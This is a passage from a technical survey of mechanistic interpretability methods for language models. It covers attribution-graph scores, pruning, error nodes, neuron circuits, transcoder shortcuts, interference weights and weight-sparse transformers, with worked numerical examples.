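The error node's influence on the output is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The tokens have the other 0.85, so the replacement score is 0.85. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and f1, f2 and f3 weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 2.3. A quarter of f1's input comes from the error node, while the output, f2 and f3 get no input from it. The completeness score is therefore (1 + 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.4)/2.3, or about 0.93.

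Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts each explained step, even if the path later leads back to an error node. The replacement score falls as paths get longer, since each additional step can lead to an error node. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer's MLP output, had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

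Path length alone could account for most of that gap. In a separate comparison, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If every step loses the same share to errors, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. This calculation is rough, and it does not show whether the model itself takes as few steps as the cross-layer transcoder's paths suggest.

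### What pruning does to the graph

Pruned nodes count as errors, so the same scores measure how much coverage the graph lost through pruning. Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for a prompt about an acronym.

| Share of node influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 80% to 70% removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12. The default threshold is therefore already in the range where each removed node causes a relatively large loss of completeness, and it leaves nearly a third of the weighted input unexplained.

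With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Most of the edges disappear because pruning removes the nodes they connect. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges, and the 98% threshold for edges would have to remove about four fifths of those.

Pruning shrinks a graph less if the graph has already been capped. Mazur and colleagues start pruning at 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. The same two cut-offs reduce the nodes 2.4-fold and the edges tenfold, leaving tens of thousands of edges. This pruning raises the average error in accounting for each feature's input by about four percentage points.

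Many pruned language-model graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at once, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode because all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D.

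Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Their published diagrams show only selected supernodes, so the pruned graph's completeness score doesn't apply to them. The researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem.

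Researchers also select cases before drawing any diagrams. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This is a sensible way to find mechanisms, but the published cases can't show how often a randomly chosen graph would be understandable.

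### How much the error nodes carry

Error nodes receive no edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Keeping more nodes would not have helped, because the transcoder had no suitable features to keep.

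The same problem affects the circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose nodes are autoencoder features and error terms. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, but they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. An error term also counts as one node, even though it is a whole vector of unexplained activity and can do far more than a single feature. They therefore also tested circuits without error nodes, for a fairer comparison with neurons.

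*RelP* (Jafari et al., 2025) repeated the test and found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This makes sense because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so an error there can contain anything those layers computed. A circuit that includes error nodes can therefore pass a faithfulness test even if much of its computation goes through nodes that nobody can interpret.

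Smaller circuits also explain less of the model's behaviour. A circuit that explains "the majority of performance" is enough to locate important features, but it could leave almost half of the behaviour unexplained. Researchers may label and discuss only part of that circuit.

### Neurons as an alternative

A graph built from neurons would have no error nodes, since neurons are the model's own units. But researchers have generally assumed that neuron circuits would be much larger than feature circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that two choices made neurons look worse than they are.

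Arora and colleagues first had to choose what to count as a neuron. They used the MLP's neuron activations, before its last matrix mixes them. Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which are sums over many neurons. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They think this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with individual neurons.

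The scoring method also made a difference. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, with RelP, which takes one. RelP freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, much as an attribution graph does, and treats each neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. Where the model multiplies two signals together, RelP halves the gradient through each so that the total isn't counted twice. These changes affect only the scores, and they tested the circuits on the original model.

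On subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, averaged over four versions of the task, and removing those neurons destroyed almost all of the behaviour. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be about as large. This is strong evidence that neurons can form small circuits, although the task is simple and uses a narrow set of sentence templates.

The edges were much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. Their best method passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. A list of 200 important neurons is manageable, but the connections among them have a long tail, and a diagram of 100,000 edges is too large for a reader to understand.

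To show what they could learn from neurons, Arora and colleagues traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were each at least 0.5% of the total. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital. But the 23 neurons are 9% of the circuit and were chosen partly because their descriptions made sense. The faithfulness of the 200-neuron agreement circuits doesn't apply to them.

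It is also unclear whether neurons are as easy to understand as features. Human raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* found autoencoder features significantly more interpretable than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they selected neurons by activation, which Arora and colleagues consider an unfair baseline. Such scores should also be treated with caution because Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. For now, neurons look like a strong baseline that anyone proposing a new feature method should include.

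### When the graph has too few steps

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to shorten paths. A model may repeat and strengthen the same feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders show every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row with per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. But they also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction, and they warned that the graph could be unfaithful if the model works that way.

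Georg Lange and colleagues built a case in which the right answer is known, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). Their model has two MLP layers and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. They set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, using functions such as max(0, a − b − 1), and one neuron in the second layer checks whether both pairs differ. The circuit therefore has two steps.

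The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. It had learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write that answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder had therefore replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of single steps. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, did use the second layer.

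The training loss favors the shortcut of letting an early feature write later results without representing the steps that produce them. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for an active feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of N layers, that length is √N. One feature writing to nine layers therefore has a length of 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 9.

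Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but the contribution grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders. These patterns fit the theory, but they would also appear if the cross-layer transcoder were correctly merging repeated features.

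Lange and colleagues' most specific example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's output to "selling". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". They found no matching features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text.

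The two graphs would lead a researcher to different conclusions about whether the model uses general grammar here. The experiments with the verb features favour the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit and that the per-layer transcoders might have introduced an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal that published *Circuit Tracing*, uses a small model that computes absolute values to show that ordinary transcoders can also depart from a model's mechanism.

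Some readers of Lange and colleagues' post questioned whether the difference matters. One pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function correctly. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange thought this was worth testing, but said two different mechanisms could agree even on unfamiliar inputs.

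A researcher relying on the cross-layer graph would wrongly predict the effect of an intervention inside the toy model. Setting the four intermediate values to zero makes the second-layer neuron inactive, so the answer changes whenever it was true. In the graph, the answer comes directly from first-layer features and not from those values, so the researcher would expect no change.

Changing the pruning threshold can't fix this, because pruning only removes nodes and edges, and the step from the intermediate values to the answer is missing from the graph before pruning begins. Even a graph that kept 100% of the influence would show a single step. The problem wouldn't lower the replacement score either, since the shortcut leaves no reconstruction error on any of the 16 inputs.

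Fixing the problem itself would require changing the transcoder. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's output vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 instead of 3. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not short ones.

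Until there is a working fix, a researcher can check a suspicious single step in the graph by cutting the connection between the two layers in the original model. If the behaviour persists, the layers may only be adding to the same feature. If it breaks, as it does in the toy model, the later layer depends on something the earlier one computed, and the graph has left out a step.

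## Reading connections from the weights across all inputs

A researcher using attribution graphs to learn what a feature does in general would need graphs for many prompts and could still miss an important prompt. The model's weights are the same on all prompts, so a description built from them would apply to all of them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) compares this goal to reading a computer program.

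Many of the connections in the weights are useless. Olah, Turner and Conerly write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding these connections was the main motivation for studying attribution graphs. A connection between two features that are never active together doesn't appear in any attribution graph. A description that covers all prompts needs another way to exclude such connections.

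### How crowding creates interference weights

The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the direction the first writes to the residual stream and the direction the second reads from it. If the first writes (0.6, 0.8) and the second reads (1, 0), the virtual weight is 0.6. Paths through attention heads have virtual weights too, but the attention pattern scales their contribution differently on each prompt.

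The simplest case of crowding is two features that share a single dimension. The first feature writes +1 to it and the second writes −1. Two later units read from that dimension, the first with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. Each feature therefore has a virtual weight of 1 to its intended unit, but also a virtual weight of −1 to the other unit. The interference weights are as large in magnitude as the useful ones.

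A ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, removes the interference when only one of the two features is active. When both are active at the same strength, they cancel and both units output zero. According to Shi and colleagues, a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Virtual weights describe only the linear step, so they include all the interference that the ReLU then removes.

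Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) gives a general formula for this leakage. Suppose the source features have directions p and the target features have directions q, all of length 1, and W*_kl is the weight that a network with enough room would use between source k and target l. The virtual weight from source i to target j is then roughly

Σ W*_kl (p_i · p_k)(q_j · q_l)

summed over all k and l. The term with k = i and l = j is the intended weight, and the others leak in from other connections. If two sources overlap by 0.3 and their targets by 0.2, an intended weight of 1 between one pair adds 0.06 to the virtual weight between the other pair. Thousands of such terms can add up to more than an intended weight. The formula assumes that the ideal weights simply add up when the network compresses them, which Olah and colleagues later came to doubt. Two features that both need doubling, for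 example, can share a single weight of 2.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how leakage can also help when features tend to occur together, because their overlap can strengthen the signal for each. So researchers can't identify interference weights from geometry alone and have to check how a weight affects the model's behaviour.

### A toy model with a known answer

Olah and colleagues trained a small network to copy 100 features through only 20 dimensions:

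x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally each feature would connect only to its own copy, so any other connection is interference. When Olah and colleagues trained the network again from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In this network, the useful weights were also the largest, so a threshold on size would have found them. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and each output depends on a few different inputs. In this case, the useful and useless weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models.

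The experiments led to two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value the network would learn if it could set every connection separately. The second is based on how the loss changes when the weight is removed. A weight of 0.8 whose ideal value is 1 contains −0.2 of interference by the first definition, but it is useful by the second because removing it raises the loss.

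Both definitions require too much computation for a large model. A transcoder with 10 million features has roughly 100 trillion pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

### Correcting for features that never meet

A much cheaper approach is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic about how often its two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used with their transcoders, is

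ERA = V · E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

where V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. E is the average over a large body of text. The target-weighted version, TWERA, which Anthropic researchers introduced alongside attribution graphs, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

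Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 2. It has a virtual weight of 5 to target P, which is never active on the same tokens as the source. It has a virtual weight of 0.5 to target Q, which has an activation of 1 on half of the tokens where the source is active and is inactive everywhere else. ERA and TWERA are both 0 for P. For Q, ERA is 0.5 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.005, and TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If Q were also active on many tokens where the source is not, its ERA would stay the same, but its TWERA would fall because the source would account for a smaller share of Q's activity.

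Both scores can miss inhibition. If a strong negative weight keeps its target inactive whenever the source is active, the two features are never active together, so the weight scores 0 despite its strong effect. TWERA can also give a high score to a tiny virtual weight whose features are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA can differ greatly from the original transcoder weights and depends on the dataset used to count co-activations.

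*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) rebuilt the harder toy model and compared these scores with two other methods. One averages gradients at random points between two inputs, and the other learns a ranking of the weights by training masks of many different sizes. Both identified the useful weights far better than ERA and TWERA did. With one version of the learned ranking, keeping only the top-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower loss than the full network, presumably because this removed the harmful weights.

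This shows that the scoring method can matter a great deal in a case where a small set of useful weights exists. With the settings Arora and colleagues used, only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections should be nonzero. No one knows whether the connections between a language model's features are nearly that sparse.

### Expanding a small transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real, though very small, language model. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. They trained it on English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP.

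The model has no normalisation, so every path between two of its nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. Turner and colleagues multiplied out all these products, which expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
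| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs that set attention | 104.9 million |

Adding back the transcoder's error makes the expanded model's output exactly the same as the original's, but Turner and colleagues don't assign this error to any virtual weight.

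Interference is unavoidable here because the token embeddings and the output map contain only about 2.1 million numbers between them, but determine 16.8 million virtual weights from tokens to logits. Training can't set each of those weights to its best value, because changing one of the underlying numbers changes thousands of virtual weights. For the same reason, nobody can delete just one virtual weight by editing the original model.

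### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score every virtual weight by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If a is the list of changes the weight makes to the logits, and p is the list of next-token probabilities, effectiveness is

½ E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p is the variance of the changes, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. This quantity, based on the Fisher information, approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that runs straight to the logit of token j, it simplifies to

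½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is tiny for a token the model considers very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The smaller weight is a thousand times as effective.

For each weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculated the feature's activation without that weight. This captures inhibition, since removing a negative weight can switch a feature on. They estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

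Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight to the logit of token j, it is

E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the right token)]

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.2. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.86 if that token is correct and lowers it by about 0.14 if it is not. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the token is correct more than about 14% of the time.

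Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out whether a weight is helpful on average takes a lot of text. Helpfulness also has no formula that is quick to compute for weights that don't connect directly to the logits. Turner and colleagues therefore measured it for selected examples and for random samples, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

### When the largest weight is useless

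The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and its largest virtual weight to any logit is for "utions", a nonsensical continuation that never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, so the weight is harmful and removing it can only lower the loss. But the weight hardly matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths make "utions" very unlikely.

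Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list. The top weights from "IN" then all go to upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. This example is especially convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens. It doesn't depend on the transcoder, so a badly learned feature can't explain the result.

But large weights are sometimes a good guide to a feature's real connections. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights are for the East Asian full stop and for the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness instead of by weight hardly changes the list.

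Effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest raw weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights still rank among the helpful ones, because a weight that often pushes predictions the wrong way also has high effectiveness.

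The scores also helped Turner and colleagues explain a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repeated blocks of program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two sets of inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. Looking only at the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. The most effective weights are the one from the line-break token and the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code, both on line breaks and on other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from responding strongly to the other whitespace.

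### How much can be cut

These examples cover only a small part of the model. To see the overall pattern, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

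They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the right token about 1% less probability on average. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that assigns every token the same probability. Removing 85% of the weights reverses about 1.4% of that improvement.

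Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every size. This held within each family of connections, except for negative weights from features to logits, and is strong evidence against using magnitude to decide which virtual weights to cut. But effectiveness varies smoothly over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the weights that matter and those that don't, so any threshold is still a choice.

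The pruned model is also about 17 times the size of the original transformer, even with just 15% of its virtual weights. Keeping only 1% of them brings it down to roughly the original size but seriously damages its predictions.

### The scoring rule or the features

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether a better score would let them discard more weights. They estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping every such weight in this one-layer model would leave about 158 million weights in its description.

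That figure overstates the problem, since noise alone would make about half of the active weights look helpful. Turner and colleagues report that even the weights whose helpfulness is statistically clear amount to tens of percent. But many of those have tiny effects, so it is fairer to ask how many weights supply most of the benefit. Turner and colleagues ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and added up the positive values.

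| Share of total helpfulness kept | Share of weights needed | Weights in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | 45 million |

The 2.43% figure is more encouraging, but it rests on only about 190 sampled weights, each representing about 43,000 in the full model. If a few extremely helpful weights are rarer than that, the sample could have missed them, and the true share would be smaller. Helpfulness is also measured by removing one weight at a time. In the line-break example, removing one of two inputs that cancel could do damage even if removing both would not, so a count of individually helpful weights may be too high. But several weights that back each other up could all look dispensable.

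Turner and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the choice of features. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of a weight's value, and it shows that tens of percent of the weights do something useful. Pruning by effectiveness already gets down to a similar share before the loss gets much worse, so they see little room for a better pruning score. They would prefer to look for a better basis, a different set of units in which to write the same computation.

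For example, suppose the model has learned that any of 500 tokens that end a word can precede any of 500 tokens that begin one. With one weight for each pair of tokens, describing this pattern takes 250,000 weights, all of them helpful. With a unit for "a word has just ended", it takes 1,000, half leading into the unit and half leading out. No scoring rule could reduce the first description to the second, because the second uses a unit that the first doesn't have.

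The argument is convincing if the goal is to keep every helpful weight, but weaker if 90% of the benefit is enough, because the gap between 2.43% and the 15% or 30% in the pruning test leaves room for a better scoring method. The learned rankings in *Matryoshka Attribution* are an obvious candidate, since they account for what else has been removed, but Arora and colleagues tried them on interference weights only in the toy model. Better features would help with either goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of their transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

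### Limits of a one-layer result

In a one-layer model, every feature writes directly to the logits, so the formulas for effectiveness are fairly simple. In a deeper model, an early feature acts through later features and attention patterns, so its effect on the output is much harder to estimate. Normalisation would also change the strength of each path from prompt to prompt. Turner and colleagues say their two measures don't scale well to the largest models, except for connections to the logits, and they recommend further work on scores that take less compute, like ERA and TWERA.

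The shares of helpful and harmful weights could also be quite different in other models. A larger model has more dimensions but probably represents many more features too, and one layer isn't enough to tell how the balance changes. This model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

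Both measures depend on the text used to calculate them, whatever the size of the model. A connection that never matters on ordinary text could still matter on an input designed to activate two features that are normally never active together. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They think it is probably safe to ignore interference weights when checking whether a model's goals are acceptable, but they aren't fully convinced. Someone studying deliberate attacks would have good reason to keep these weights.

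## Training transformers with most weights exactly zero

Turner and colleagues found too many useful connections to read, however they ranked them. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, try to avoid this problem by limiting the number of connections while the model trains.

Leo Gao explains this choice in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, which autoencoders and transcoders are trained to produce. Circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most others. A model can easily have sparse activations without sparse connections. In the model that Turner and colleagues expanded, for example, every transcoder feature had a virtual weight to every token.

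Weight sparsity means most weights are zero. If we treat neurons and residual channels as the features, this automatically gives circuit sparsity. Gao mentions another route, Jacobian sparse autoencoders, whose training favours features with few connections between them. He prefers weight sparsity because it is a simple way to be sure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. But he calls the expense of training these models terrible, and he regards having to train a new model at all as a drawback.

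### Cutting weights during training

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. They are trained on Python code generated by larger language models. At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates all the weights. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and this limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

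The optimiser still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight returns if its next update makes it larger than the smallest weight currently kept.

The limit on nonzero weights starts with every weight allowed and tightens linearly over the first half of training. If the final share is 0.1%, the model still has about half its weights a quarter of the way through training. After 49% of training, about 2% of the weights are still nonzero, and the next 1% of training removes 95% of those. This may be why Gao and colleagues got better results for their largest and sparsest models by spreading the tightening over 80% of training. They also raise the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L0 as the number of nonzero weights, L0, falls. Without this increase, gradual tightening brought no benefit.

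Three other rules affect what the finished model looks like:

- Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that this rule hurts the model's predictions, and they aren't sure they would use it again. It may also keep useless neurons alive.
- At most points in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through, and the rest become zero. Some activation sparsity gave smaller circuits for a given capability, but too much made the trade-off worse.
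- A dense table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table saves the sparse weights from having to memorise which tokens often follow which, and its entries are easy to read.

Keeping only the largest weights is magnitude thresholding, the same rule that did so much damage when Turner and colleagues applied it to virtual weights. Here, though, the model can adapt because the weights are cut during training. In the earlier example, a unit has a thousand weak inputs that add up to 10. Cutting them raises the loss, and further training may make up the missing amount in another way. A single large weight from one neuron can replace the inputs if they all carry much the same signal. If they carry a thousand different pieces of information, that information has to be represented elsewhere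 in the model or it is lost.

Gao and colleagues also tried training with the hard concrete distribution, the relaxed on/off variable that Bhaskar and colleagues use for masks. On a toy language task, this method gave slightly higher loss than magnitude thresholding at every level of sparsity.

### Circuit size and capability

To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it chooses between "in" and a colon, depending on whether the code has started a for loop or a while loop. For each task, they used their mask-training algorithm to find the smallest circuit that reaches the target error, and counted its edges. They then took the geometric mean of these counts over the tasks.

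Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, at every target error they tried. Some of this gap arises because their algorithm removes nodes but not single edges, which inflates the edge count in a dense model. A method that removed both might shrink the dense circuits considerably, but they don't test one. The comparison does show that the sparse model needs far fewer connections when the algorithm keeps every edge between the remaining nodes.

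Sparsity also makes the models worse at predicting code. With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both the loss and the circuits.

Suppose a model has a million nonzero weights spread over 10,000 neurons and channels, or 100 for each. Doubling the width with the same number of nonzero weights leaves 50 for each, so a researcher has fewer connections to follow from each one. The wider model can also represent everything the narrower one could, because it can leave the additional neurons unused. More training data, by contrast, improved the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

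Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these circuits by replacing the activations of each circuit's nodes with their averages and leaving the rest of the network alone. The model's performance on the tasks collapsed, although each circuit is a tiny fraction of the network, so the model is unlikely to have a complete backup elsewhere. The test doesn't show that a circuit works the same way inside the full model as it does alone. Drori reproduced the main results and argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that it sometimes doesn't.

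### A circuit that closes strings

Small circuits are useful only if a person can understand them. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Each neuron writes to its own channel of the residual stream.

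An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector channel as its key and the classifier channel as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the position where the key is large, which is the opening quote. It copies the classifier's value from there to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

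Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at a single value across all the pretraining text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant query therefore keeps about 82% of the query's benefit on ordinary code. This is a good approximation, but the query must also do something else on other text.

Some of the nodes keep their meaning outside the task. Across the whole pretraining set, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is clean, and say other nodes are less so.

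### A circuit that counts brackets

The next task is to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. This circuit takes three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 adds these channels together and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to another channel, which represents how deeply the list is nested.
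3. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the head's attention unless the nesting signal is strong enough. When the signal is strong, the head writes a value that favours two closing brackets.

An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so this method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the head's threshold is 0.15.

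| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Both failures occurred. A comment containing unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made even the unpruned model predict only one closing bracket. As the lists got longer, the value in the nesting channel fell, and the errors closely tracked that fall.

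This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score on the original prompts, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find it. Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on the long lists. They probably use some kind of average too, though they needn't have the same circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, which fits the idea that they learn similar things but doesn't show how they compute them.

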